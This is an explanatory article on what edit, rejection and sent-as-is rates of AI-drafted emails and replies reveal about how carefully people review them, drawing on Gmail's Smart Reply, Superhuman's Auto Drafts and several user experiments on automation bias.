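# Edit, rejection and sent-as-is rates of AI-drafted messages as evidence of how closely people review them

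## What an unchanged draft can and cannot show

An AI draft is a message, or part of one, that software writes and offers to a person, who decides whether to send it. The practice reached the general public in 2015, when Google introduced Smart Reply, which put three ready-made answers under an incoming email. Assistants now write whole emails, replies to patients, customer-service chats and formal letters. In most of these settings, someone is meant to check the text before it goes out. This check is important because the sender is responsible for the message. A doctor, for example, is responsible for what a patient reads even if software wrote it.

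Few organisations observe how staff check AI-drafted messages. Instead, they use logs of the draft, the final text and some timestamps to calculate how often staff reject drafts, edit them or send them unchanged. A high share of unchanged drafts could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them before sending, and the share alone seldom shows which.

### The life of one draft

Suppose a tenant, Dana, writes to ask a property manager when the plumber is coming. The manager's software drafts a reply: "Hi Dana, the plumber will come on Tuesday at 10. Please make sure someone is home." The visit is actually on Thursday, as the manager's calendar correctly shows.

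The manager may never see this draft because she may already have answered from her phone, so the number of drafts generated can exceed the number shown. Software can also record whether a draft appeared on screen. Google Cloud's *Send feedback to Agent Assist*, a developer's guide to a tool that suggests answers to customer-service staff, describes two yes-or-no fields for each suggested reply, "displayed" and "clicked". Neither field records whether anyone read the reply after it was displayed.

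The nearest substitute is read time, the interval between opening a message and acting on it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) used a Dutch hospital's audit logs to measure read time from the last view of the patient's message to the start of the reply. They measured writing time separately, from the start of the reply to when it was sent. Read time includes time the doctor spends reading the patient's question, reading the draft, looking something up or talking to a colleague. The researchers excluded intervals above ten minutes as probable interruptions.

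The utilisation rate is the share of occasions with a draft available on which the manager starts from it, whatever she does to it afterwards. If she presses "start with draft" and deletes every word, she has still used it. Some people press the button by mistake, and Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues looked separately at replies with less than a 10% word match to the draft, partly to find such cases. Rejection covers the occasions when she doesn't start from the draft: she ignores it, dismisses it, deletes it and writes her own, or never replies.

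If she keeps the draft, she may edit it. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the sent text. Correcting "Tuesday" to "Thursday" takes two changes, inserting an h and replacing the e with an r. Replacing "Hi" with "Good morning" takes eleven. Correcting the day saves Dana a wasted morning, but it scores less than a fifth as much as changing the greeting, which doesn't alter the substance. Scores based on shared words don't reflect the importance of the edit in this example either, since correcting the day and replacing "Hi" with "Hello" both leave 15 of the 16 words in place.

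A message can be classed as "nearly identical" to its draft even when the reviewer corrected an error. Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, studied drafted replies to patients at a Wisconsin health system. They measured edit distance on a scale where 1 means no change, and labelled scores from 0.975 to 0.9999 "nearly identical". The corrected message to Dana has two edits in 83 characters, which gives a score of 0.976 (1 − 2/83), so it would fall in that category even though the reviewer caught the only error in the draft.

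The sent-as-is rate is the share of drafts sent with no changes, and it means little without knowing which total was used to calculate it. Afshar and colleagues counted 7,605 drafts, of which doctors used 1,327. In 202 cases, the draft was identical or nearly identical to the message sent, which is under 3% of all drafts and about 15% of those used. Only 18 drafts matched exactly, or 0.2% of all drafts and 1.4% of those used. Google's well-known 10% figure for Smart Reply is a share of replies sent from phones, not of suggestions shown.

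Calculating the sent-as-is rate from only the drafts chosen, rather than all the drafts shown, also hides some of the reviewing. Suppose a manager is shown 100 drafts, 10 of which contain errors. She reads them before choosing, rejects 40, including 8 of the faulty ones, and sends the other 60 unchanged. Her sent-as-is rate is 100% of drafts chosen but 60% of drafts shown, and her rejections kept 8 of the 10 faulty drafts from being sent.

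Evidence about how closely a draft was checked can also appear after it is sent. If Dana waits at home on Tuesday because the draft gave the wrong day, and then complains, the manager writes back, "Sorry, Thursday." That apology is better evidence about the original check than anything recorded before it, but it is in a separate message, so the first message still counts as sent as is.

### Endorsement, passive acceptance and automation bias

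Suppose the draft has the right day. On Monday the manager reads it, checks her calendar and sends it. This is endorsement, because she has judged that the text says what she wants to say. The following week she sends a similar draft while talking on the phone, without having checked it enough to notice a fault. This is passive acceptance. An entry that records only the draft and the sent text is the same in both cases. Real reviewing often falls somewhere between the two, as when she checks the day but not the hour. Review depth is how far a review goes from passive acceptance towards endorsement.

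*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language model applications, makes the same distinction in different terms. It separates ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. It also relays a warning from the literature that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough, and AI-drafted messages are very fluent.

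Tool designers sometimes need to assume that people click on a suggestion mainly when it matches their intent. *Enhancing AI Assisted Writing with One-Shot Implicit Negative Feedback* (2024) makes this assumption for a writing assistant that learns from the suggested replies a user passes over. Its limitations section acknowledges that clicks may also depend on the suggestion's formality, the user's own style, and how much the user likes AI-written text.

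There is another complication, which has nothing to do with care. The manager might have typed the very same sentence herself. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that counting acceptances does not separate people who rely on the machine from people whose own judgement happens to agree with it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. Write y_H for the answer the person would give alone, y_AI for the machine's answer and a for the final one. Their reliance level is

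γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H),

the probability that the person goes with the machine, given that the two differ. Where they agree, reliance has no defined value. An experimenter can collect y_H by asking for an answer before showing the machine's. A mail program has no such record, because nobody writes the reply first and asks for the draft second.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and miss its mistakes or omissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes that people discount information that contradicts the output, and Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make such information part of the concept. If the manager's calendar also listed the visit for Tuesday, she would send the same wrong message, but it would be an ordinary mistake, not automation bias.

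In the best-known demonstration, a 1992 flight simulator study recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them followed the advice, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, a quarter shut down the wrong engine. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

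Jovchevski and colleagues divide the bias into a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. The weak form is close to passive acceptance. The strong form makes it harder to equate endorsement with good review. Suppose a manager sees Thursday in her calendar and a different day in the draft, and decides that the software must have newer information. She has read the draft, judged it and endorsed it, but Dana still waits at home on the wrong day.

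### The arithmetic of the sent-as-is rate

Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, and d the chance that the reviewer corrects an error that is there. The chance that a given draft undergoes a correction is then qd, and the chance that it does not is 1 − qd. Reviewers also change drafts for reasons unconnected with errors, tone above all. Let s be the chance of that. A draft goes out untouched only if neither kind of change happens, and if the two are independent their probabilities multiply. The sent-as-is rate, counted here out of drafts chosen, is

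U = (1 − s)(1 − qd).

The share of messages that reach the recipient with an uncorrected error is q(1 − d). This share does not depend on s, because changing a greeting does not correct a wrong day.

Suppose two people each review the same 100 drafts, 10 of which contain an error. One reads carefully, corrects 9 of the 10 errors and leaves the tone alone. The other doesn't read the drafts but retypes the greeting on 9 of them. Both send 91 drafts unchanged. The table also has a second pair, in which the software makes an error in only 1 draft in 100 and the non-reader has stopped retyping greetings.

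| Reviewer | q | d | s | Sent as is | Faulty messages sent, per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0 | 91% | 1 |
| Non-reader who alters greetings | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 91% | 10 |
| Careful reader, better drafts | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 | 99.1% | 0.1 |
| Non-reader, better drafts | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

In the first pair, both people changed nine drafts, so the rates are equal, but they changed different drafts and the outcomes differ tenfold. Guo and colleagues use the term "discrimination loss" for what a person loses by following the machine on the wrong occasions, even though the overall frequency is the same. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also hold that studies should measure how well people tell good advice from bad, and that agreement with the machine is not a substitute for that measure.

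In the second pair the rates do differ, but only by 0.9 percentage points, which is hard to see in practice. A careful reader who handles 100 such drafts a month will find nothing to correct in about four months out of ten, and in those months her log is identical to that of someone who never reads the drafts. When s is zero, the difference in rates between careful review and no review is qd, so it shrinks as the drafts improve. Small differences in reviewers' taste in greetings easily affect the rates more than the difference that remains.

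The detection rate d may also change as the error rate q falls. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note the paradox that a more accurate system can strengthen trust and so make automation bias more likely. Suppose errors fall from one draft in ten to one in a hundred, and the careful reader, now more trusting, catches only 50% of them instead of 90%. Errors in drafts fall by a factor of ten, but faulty messages sent only halve, from 1 per 100 to 0.5, while the sent-as-is rate climbs from 91% to 99.5%.

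Using a single d for all errors is also a simplification. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing controlling precedent. A lawyer can check the citation against the record, but nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the work. Similarly, if the draft to Dana doesn't mention that the water will be off all morning, the manager can read every word carefully and agree with all of it. For errors of this kind, d may be close to zero even when the reader is conscientious.

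Treating corrections and tone changes as independent is also a simplification. Someone who rewrites the tone of a message has at least looked at it, and is probably more likely to spot the wrong day. When the same drafts tend to get both kinds of edit, more drafts are sent unchanged than the formula gives.

Every corrected draft is a changed draft, so qd cannot exceed 1 − U, and d ≤ (1 − U)/q. If 20 of every 100 drafts are known to be faulty and 95 are sent unchanged, reviewers changed only 5, so at least 15 faulty drafts got through. A high sent-as-is rate can therefore prove that review failed if the error rate is known and high enough, but no sent-as-is rate can prove that review worked, because s could account for every change.

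Epidemiologists face the same problem when a medical test makes mistakes. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how to estimate the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive. In its example, 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, but the estimated share with HIV fell to 2.4% after correcting for the test's error rates. If an edit is like a positive result and a fault in the draft is like the illness, changes of tone are false positives. The medical correction requires separate validation data on the test's accuracy, and it fails when sick and healthy people test positive equally often. It would fail in the same way for someone who changes greetings without reading the drafts, because they edit sound and faulty drafts at the same rate.

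### What would separate the two readers

The most direct remedy is to plant errors in some drafts. The detection rate, meaning the share of these drafts whose error the person corrects or stops, then estimates d without a guess at s. Researchers have done this with doctors, who missed a good many of the errors. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, suggests something similar for automated decisions. In *Human review*, it asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the system, and lists as a further option "mystery shopping", in which the reviewer is deliberately given misleading information. The override log alone has the same weakness as any edit rate, but the misleading information provides known errors to check it against. However, people who suspect a test read more closely than usual.

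Reading time is easier to collect, but it can only rule out a proper reading, not confirm one. An adult reads roughly four words a second, so the 16 words to Dana need about four seconds, before any look at the calendar. Someone who sends the message after one second cannot have read it properly, but someone who sends it after forty seconds may have checked it carefully or taken a phone call. Product logs do not always record reading time. In Google Cloud's guide, the feedback for summaries includes a start time and a submission time, from which the software calculates how long the agent spent reviewing or editing, but the feedback for suggested replies has only the two yes-or-no fields.

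The remaining approach is to withhold the draft on a random tenth of messages and see what people write unaided. Their replies can be used to estimate the average y_H, the missing term in Guo and colleagues' definition, though not its value for each message. Measuring automation bias requires a closer match. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, describes a measure that counts the cases in which a person abandons a correct first judgement for a wrong suggestion, so the first judgement must be on record for the same case. Even without that record, withholding drafts provides a baseline that edit logs lack, because people also make mistakes when they write alone. The manager, for example, would sometimes type Tuesday when she meant Thursday.

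## Gmail's Smart Reply and the email assistants that followed it

Smart Reply launched in November 2015 in the phone version of Inbox by Gmail, a separate email app that Google ran at the time. In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) explain that the team had studied several million emails with their replies and found that about a quarter of the replies were 20 words or shorter, counting punctuation marks as words. The team reasoned that if software could guess these short replies, someone on a phone could send them with one tap.

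### How the software picked three replies

Smart Reply first filtered incoming emails with a small neural network that estimated the chance that the recipient would answer each one from a phone. The estimate was based on the words of the email and on signs that the sender and recipient knew each other, such as whether the sender was in the recipient's address book. The filter blocked newsletters and automatic notices, which need no reply, and emails with open-ended questions or sensitive topics, which need more than a short reply. About 11% of emails got through.

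A larger network then scored possible replies by how likely each was as an answer to that email. It could choose only from a fixed set. Google had built this set from the sentences people send most often and meant it to exclude replies that were ungrammatical, rude or too familiar ("thanks hon!").

The best-scoring replies tended to be nearly identical, so Google grouped the permitted replies by intent and allowed only one from each group in the final three. The network also strongly favoured positive replies. If the top two replies included a clear yes and the top three contained no refusal, the system replaced the third with a refusal. For the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the final three were "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version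 that kept both the filter and the rule about refusals.

This design left few errors for a reviewer to catch. A common sentence is unlikely to contain a wrong price or an invented name, and the filter had already removed the difficult emails. The main remaining error was a reply the user didn't mean, such as accepting an invitation for a day when they were busy.

### What Google's 10% counts

Kannan and colleagues report that people used Smart Reply for 10% of all mobile replies, and they call this share their most important measure. Smart Reply offered suggestions for 11% of incoming emails. Because the 10% is a share of outgoing replies, the two figures don't show that people used nearly all of the suggestions.

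Suppose someone receives 50 emails a day and answers five, all from her phone. This is roughly in line with a Yahoo estimate, cited by Fast Company (2026), that the average person gets dozens of emails a day and acts on fewer than five. Suggestions appear on an average of 5.5 of her emails a day, and she uses one in 10% of her replies, or once every two days. Her utilisation rate is therefore about 9%, which means she passes over all three suggestions ten times out of eleven. If she answered 20 emails a day instead, the same 10% would give a utilisation rate of 36%, so Google's figure is compatible with both rates.

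The 10% also includes replies that people edited. Brueck (2016), in *Gmail Wants to Speed Up Email Replies*, noted that users could send a suggestion as it was or change it first. In May 2017 Google reported a higher figure, 12% of replies in Inbox on mobile, and Bullock (2017), in *Save time with Smart Reply in Gmail*, told users that they could send a suggestion immediately or add to it. A reply counts towards the 12% even if the sender added several sentences to the suggestion. The figure is therefore only an upper limit on the share of mobile replies that were unedited suggestions, and it doesn't show what share of chosen suggestions people sent unedited.

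People described the figure in stronger terms as it spread. Kannan and colleagues wrote that Smart Reply was "assisting with" replies. Digital Trends' *Let Smart Reply answer that email for you* said that one message in ten was "being sent not by humans, but by the AI". The Google vice president Prabhakar Raghavan described over 10% of Gmail replies as "machine written and human accepted", according to iTnews' *Google packs more AI into its G Suite* (2018). "Accepted" suggests that people endorsed the replies, which a count of taps cannot show. The iTnews article's opening sentence changed the figure to one in ten Gmail users, but 9to5Google's *Google Docs adds Grammar Suggestions, Drive nears 1B users* (2018) also gives it as a share of replies.

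### Whether people read before they tapped

Kannan and colleagues also found that 45% of the suggestions people used were in the first position, 35% in the second and 20% in the third. This is some evidence that people were choosing between the suggestions, because if everyone had tapped the first one out of habit it would have had all the taps, and random tapping would have given each position about a third.

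How often people choose the first suggested reply is weak evidence of how closely they review the suggestions. The model puts the likeliest answer first, so careful readers would often choose it, and careless readers might choose it only because of its position. Showing the three replies in random order would separate these explanations, since careful readers would still choose the reply they preferred and habitual tappers would keep choosing whichever came first.

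An experiment with the diversity rule gives better evidence. When Kannan and colleagues switched the rule off and showed the three top-scoring replies, the click rate fell by a relative 7.5% or so. People who tapped without reading would have had no reason to tap less, so the wording must have affected some of the choices. But most of the clicks remained. Some of those probably came from readers whose intended answer was still on offer, and others may have come from people who would have tapped anything.

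The paper also reports that the system produced about 12,900 different suggestions each day, of which users saw 78% and used 31.9%. The last figure is not a utilisation rate because it counts distinct texts, so "Thanks!" counts once whether one person taps it or a million do. The variety of texts used also doesn't show that people were reading the suggestions. The first suggestion changes from email to email, so someone who always tapped it would also send many different replies.

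The strongest reason to think people read these suggestions is that they were so easy to read. The three replies about tomorrow's meeting total 16 words, as many as the single draft to Dana about the plumber, and take about four seconds to read. They also contradict each other, so tapping one without reading it could decline a meeting the user wanted to attend. With a single draft, the user doesn't have to make such a choice, and the easiest option is to send it.

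Even so, users can't fully check a reply just by reading it. A user can read "Sure, I'll be there" and send that promise without remembering that she has a dentist's appointment at the same time.

Reply suggestions soon spread to other companies' products. *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2019) lists them in Skype, Outlook, LinkedIn and Facebook Messenger. It also aims to improve the click rate, which has the same limits in those products as in Gmail.

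### From sentence endings to whole emails

In 2018 Google added Smart Compose to Gmail, which suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Gmail Smart Compose* that it saved users over a billion characters of typing a week. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users, so the average saving was less than one character per user per week, though many of those users probably write few emails. Adapting suggestions to each person's style raised the click rate by around 6% in relative terms. The paper does not give the click rate, so the gain could be from 10% to 10.6% or from 50% to 53%.

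A test that Chen and colleagues ran on emails people had already written is more useful here. They gave the model the start of a sentence and checked whether its suggestion exactly matched the words that came next, counting only suggestions that the model was confident enough to show. For one version of the model, 85% of one-word suggestions matched, but 32% of five-word suggestions did. The overall match rate was 67%, because most suggestions are short. Accepting a matching suggestion would have saved some typing and left the email exactly as it was. Guo and colleagues' reliance measure is undefined in those cases, because the person and the model agree.

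The drop from 85% to 32% over five words shows how quickly this kind of agreement fades. A person would almost never have typed an 80-word draft in exactly the same words. Someone who accepts a suggested next word may have been about to type it, but someone who sends a paragraph unchanged has accepted wording that isn't their own, and they can only know that it says what they mean if they have read it. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites an earlier study in which whole-email suggestions put users "in the role of editors" and made them faster.

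Chen and colleagues also removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun, rather than rely on users to catch the wrong ones. The model had suggested "Did you want to meet him" after a sentence about meeting an investor, and "Did you want to meet her" after one about a nurse. Removing them was sensible because a writer in a hurry could easily accept the wrong pronoun without noticing.

By 2024, Gmail's Help me write tool, which runs on Google's Gemini models, could draft an entire email from a short instruction. 9to5Google's *Gmail adding voice input, Gemini for Google Chat* (2024) reported Google's announcement that 70% of business customers who use the tool in Gmail or Google Docs end up using what Gemini suggests. Munis's *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (2026) gives the same figure almost two years later and attributes it to internal company data.

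Google's figure is the share of people who used a suggestion, not the share of drafts used. If 100 people each request 20 drafts and 70 of them use one draft each, the figure is 70%, even though they used only 3.5% of the drafts. It is still 70% if those 70 people use every draft they request. The figure combines emails with documents and counts only people who had asked for help. "Using" a suggestion presumably includes editing it afterwards.

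### Why "unedited" became harder to define

Google changed its drafting tools several times in 2026, and some of the changes affect how to interpret an unchanged draft. In May, Google (2026) announced that Help me write would imitate the tone of the user's earlier emails, which gives people less reason to alter a greeting or soften a sentence. This lowers s in the formula for the sent-as-is rate, so more drafts go out unchanged even if people check them as closely as before.

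The same update let the tool add information from the user's other emails and files. Google advertises drafts "complete with dates and budgets" that are "ready for your review". These drafts are closer to the message about the plumber than to "Sure, I'll be there", because a reader can judge their tone at a glance but can't tell from the draft alone whether the budget is right.

In July, Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026) announced that users could revise a draft by typing an instruction in their own words. If Dana's property manager notices that a draft gives the wrong day for a visit, she can type "the visit is on Thursday" and have Gmail rewrite it. The text she sends is then identical to the software's last version, so a log that compares only those two texts records an unedited draft. To record her correction, the log would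 have to compare the sent message with the first version or count her instruction as an edit.

Rejections can also be hard to detect. In one version of Gmail's suggested replies, users can hover over a suggestion to see the full draft before selecting it. Someone who spots a mistake this way and moves on has reviewed the draft properly without clicking anything.

Google has published usage figures since 2016, but the 10%, 12% and 70% figures are not sent-as-is rates because each combines edited and unedited text.

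### Superhuman's 60%

Superhuman, a paid email app, has published a figure for unedited drafts. It has long presented editing as something to eliminate. When it launched a feature that put three full draft replies under each conversation, it told users, "Sometimes, you wouldn't even edit." Its founder, Vohra, later promised in *New in Superhuman Mail* that users soon "wouldn't need to edit at all".

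In 2026 the company released Auto Drafts 2.0, which prepares a reply to every message that needs one. Vohra states in *Introducing* that "40% of Auto Drafts are sent within 1 day, and 60% are sent unedited". This is a vendor's claim in a product announcement, and Vohra does not explain there how the company counted or what it treats as an edit.

It also doesn't say what the 60% is a share of. If it means 60% of all drafts, at least a third of the unedited drafts go out more than a day after the software writes them, which would be odd for a product marketed for its speed. It more likely means 60% of the drafts people send. In that case, if few drafts go out after the first day, about 24% of all drafts are sent unedited (0.6 × 0.4) and most are never sent.

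On that reading, people changed 40% of the drafts they sent. If no more than 40% of the drafts contained errors, those changes could have corrected all of them, but they could also have changed only the tone.

Vohra also claims that each draft saves nine minutes. Few people spend that long typing an ordinary reply, so much of any such saving probably comes from not having to look up free times in a calendar or search the web, which Auto Drafts can do for the user. A user who repeated these steps to check the draft would lose part of the time saved.

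Auto Drafts also update themselves as facts change. This can prevent mistakes, such as offering a meeting time that is no longer free. But someone who reads a draft in the morning and sends it in the afternoon may send text they haven't read, and the message would still count as unedited.

Superhuman's users may not be typical, either. Sacra's *Gmail and Outlook threaten Superhuman*, an investor research report, puts the price at $30 to $40 a month, and users must turn on automatic replies in their settings. Microsoft's Copilot helps with drafting inside Outlook, and Sacra observes that it feels included to companies that already pay for Microsoft 365. People who pay for automatic drafts may be more willing to accept them than people who find them in their office software, so Superhuman's 60% is a poor guide to what happens in Outlook.

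The company's other statistic is even less informative. Vohra writes in *New in Superhuman AI* that the percentage of emails sent with AI doubled in 2024 and again in 2025. Without a starting point, that could be a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%.

In June 2025, LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, told Bloomberg that the site's AI writing suggestions were "not as popular as I thought", as quoted by techthrilled (2025) in *LinkedIn's AI Writing Tool Isn’t Catching On, CEO Admits*. The remark is sometimes useful as a counterweight to vendors' success stories, but it has little bearing on how closely people review AI drafts. The tool polishes public posts that members have already written (Shibu, 2025), and private messages may be different. Roslansky's explanation was about how people see LinkedIn, where users worry that others will notice the AI's style, and someone who avoids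 the tool for that reason hasn't judged any particular draft.

### Letting the software press send

In 2026 some assistants began to send emails themselves. Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent it describes as "designed to ask you first" before high-stakes actions such as sending an email. In August, TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported that Anthropic's Claude could write and send Gmail messages without asking for permission. *How to let Claude send emails for you* (Vătu, 2026) explains that users can choose to require approval. Without that requirement, messages can go out unchanged with no review, and counting them would raise the sent-as-is rate even if people checked drafts as closely as before.

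Reynar (2026), in *AI should earn the right to hit send*, proposes that people approve every AI-drafted customer reply at first, then let the AI send the kinds of reply it keeps getting right. The post appeared on the blog of a company that sells such software. The proposal is reasonable if someone independently checks whether the replies were right. If "right" just means approved without edits, the AI would qualify to send unsupervised soonest where reviewers don't check its work. If 10 of 100 drafts are faulty, a reviewer who catches nine of them approves 91 drafts unchanged, while one who approves everything unread leaves all 100 unchanged.

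## Experiments on accepting and rejecting suggested replies

Usage logs from Gmail or Superhuman contain messages that only the person replying knew how to answer correctly. In an experiment, researchers can choose the incoming email, the suggestions and the time allowed, and can withhold suggestions from some participants to see what they write unaided. Experiments are less realistic than logs, because most participants work for a small fee and nobody is waiting for their reply.

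### When people turn a suggestion down

In *Who Wrote this?*, Wenker (2023) asked 346 employees of two large German companies to answer twelve emails, adapted from the real inbox of a head of sales. For each email, participants could click on a suggested reply or type their own. One group saw suggestions from an email service's AI. A second group saw the same suggestions but had only a few seconds per email. A third saw suggestions that five employees had written. Wenker shuffled the order of the suggestions.

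The table gives the share of replies in which people clicked on a suggestion. Here, that is the sent-as-is rate as a share of suggestions shown. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Emails | Human-written suggestions | AI suggestions | AI suggestions, few seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 92.1% | 87.4% | 83.0% |
| Email 6, asks for an arrival time | 88.9% | 66.6% | 59.4% |
| Email 7, has an indirect second question | 91.6% | 90.9% | 72.9% |
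| Email 8, asks two questions | 83.3% | 69.6% | 54.0% |
| The other nine (average) | 93.5% | 91.3% | 90.0% |

People accepted suggestions less often when they were hurried. The time limit made almost no difference on nine of the emails. One of these was a note of thanks, for which everyone in the hurried group clicked on a suggestion, usually "You're welcome!" Most of the drop came from the three emails that the suggestions answered badly. For the email with two questions, 46% of the hurried group skipped the suggestions. Wenker's explanation is that people short of time don't stop to think about a doubtful suggestion, because typing a short answer is quicker.

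This is good evidence that office workers notice when a short reply fails to answer the question, even when they are in a hurry. It is weaker evidence about longer drafts. A missing arrival time is obvious to anyone who has read the email, and typing "2 pm" takes a moment. A wrong day in an 80-word draft would be harder to notice, and the draft would take longer to replace.

The participants may also have been more careful than usual, since their supervisors had asked them to answer realistically. Wenker could not test automation bias directly because the companies' works councils, which represent employees, refused questions that might touch on individual performance. But one participant volunteered that with suggestions "you don't have to read the emails quite so carefully".

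*I Can't Reply with That* (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021) examined why people reject suggested replies. The researchers interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company, then paid 259 online judges to assess 132 email-reply pairs. They chose replies they expected to cause trouble, but most were suggestions that a large email provider was using in 2019, some slightly altered.

Some of the interviewees' complaints were about replies that didn't fit the question, such as one in the past tense about something that hadn't happened yet. Many others were about replies that could be accurate but were impolite or wrong in tone for the recipient, such as cheerful replies to bad news, slang in an email to a boss, and a "no" without a reason.

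The judges saw the same replies addressed to different people. They would have sent 35.6% of them unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent. Differences in text quality can't explain this small gap, because the text was the same. A company's sent-as-is rate could therefore change slightly just because its staff were writing to different people.

Robertson and colleagues also asked the judges to improve the replies, and the judges did so in 70.2% of cases. When they changed a reply, they were seven times as likely to add words as to remove them. They added "thanks" or "thank you" to 16.4% of the replies they changed and "sorry" to 10.9%. Impolite replies gained an average of 6.9 words and confusing ones 4.2, so a longer edit doesn't necessarily mean a more serious fault, as with the greeting in the message to Dana.

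The same figures show that people will send a reply they don't think is the best one. Judges would have sent at least 35.6% of the replies unchanged, and they improved 70.2%. These add up to 105.8%, so in at least 5.8% of cases a judge would have sent the reply unchanged but also wrote a better one. Judges wrote better replies because the researchers asked them to, whereas in an ordinary inbox nobody asks and the original reply is sent.

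Replies that guessed someone's gender were among those the judges were more willing to send unchanged. For example, one email said the writer was going to the doctor, and the suggested reply was "Let me know what he says." Judges objected to guesses like this in more than 80 of their explanations. But they still rated these replies highly overall, which supports Google's decision to remove gendered pronouns from Smart Compose.

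Some rejections have nothing to do with the text. One interviewee liked a suggestion but typed it out by hand, wanting "a little bit of autonomy". Some of Wenker's participants did the same. A log that counts clicks would record these replies as rejections, even though the senders agreed with the wording.

### From single sentences to whole drafts

In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) tested how the size of a suggestion affects what people do with it. They asked 120 people interested in politics to act as staff for American legislators and answer letters from the public on topics such as health insurance and climate change. A third wrote unaided. Another third could request single-sentence suggestions, five at a time. The rest could request a full draft from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Each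 group produced 120 replies.

People who got full drafts sent 31 of their 120 replies (25.8%) unedited and edited the draft for another 87. They discarded the draft and started again for only two (1.7%). About three quarters of the text they sent came from the software. People who requested sentence suggestions used only about half of them and wrote half of the final text themselves.

So people almost never reject a suggestion when it is a whole message. A full draft nearly always contains something usable, and someone who dislikes part of it will edit that part, while someone who dislikes a one-sentence suggestion won't use it. Accepting more than 98% of full drafts therefore doesn't mean people liked that many, and rejection rates for one-line suggestions and full drafts can't be compared directly.

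The edits seem to have made the replies more helpful. Fu and colleagues asked another 1,000 people to rate the replies' helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Drafts straight from GPT-3 averaged 0.62, the versions that participants sent averaged 0.69, and replies that people wrote unaided averaged 0.57. Participants with drafts took 8.5 minutes for three letters, compared with 16.4 minutes unaided. But a helpful reply isn't necessarily correct, since a reader could find a letter very helpful even if it promised a vote that the legislator would never cast.

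*Content-Driven Local Response* deals with this problem only in the second of its two studies, by giving participants facts to check the drafts against. The first was a small trial to improve a mobile email app. Over five days, 17 people from a university network answered two long simulated emails a day. When they tapped a sentence in the email, the app suggested six possible answers to it, and they could type keywords to get better ones. They had not tried to refine nearly 80% of the suggestions they accepted, and 30% of their emails consisted entirely of unedited suggestions.

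Those two figures are weak evidence of careless acceptance. Picking one answer out of six is already a choice, and the emails were made up, so the suggestions usually had no facts to get wrong. The paper also suggests that some people may have just been trying to finish.

In the main experiment, 126 people recruited online each answered nine emails on their phones. They wrote three replies without AI, three with the sentence-by-sentence app, and three with a tool that generated whole drafts. Before each email, they read a short briefing with facts for the reply. For an invitation to a school reunion, for example, the briefing said that they were unavailable on a certain date. The software had no access to the briefing, so a draft could include the date only if the person typed it in. This is much like planting an error in the draft, except that the fault is usually an omission.

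People sent 77.8% of the emails written with the whole-draft tool without editing the text by hand. That is three times the rate Fu and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that people reviewed the drafts a third as carefully. In 82% of cases they had typed an instruction before the software wrote anything. They also rejected 28% of first drafts and asked for another, including about half of those written without an instruction and 23% of those written with one. Much of the correcting therefore happened before the final draft existed, so an edit log would miss it, as with Gmail's Help me write. The two studies also used different models and apps.

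The briefings show how well the checking worked. A key fact was missing from 13% of the replies people typed themselves, 18% of those written with whole drafts and 23% of those written with the sentence-by-sentence app. Only the rate for the sentence-by-sentence app differed significantly from the rate for typing. The rate was highest, at 49%, among the 83 emails that people had the software write without giving it any information. For the other emails written with AI, it works out at about 17%.

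Those 83 emails are the closest these experiments come to directly measuring passive acceptance. The participants had just read the missing fact and could reopen the briefing with one tap, yet they sent about half of these emails without it. Some would have forgotten the fact anyway, since 13% of typed replies also left it out. If these participants were as careful as everyone else when typing, the drafts account for the remaining 36 percentage points. But they may well have been less careful, since they chose to give the software no input.

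The paper warns that the study probably made people more willing to accept suggested replies, because a poor email had no consequences. People answering real invitations have more reason to check the date.

### Comparing drafts with unaided writing

A person who reads and approves a draft might still have written something quite different alone. Experiments that include a group writing without AI drafts can measure the average difference.

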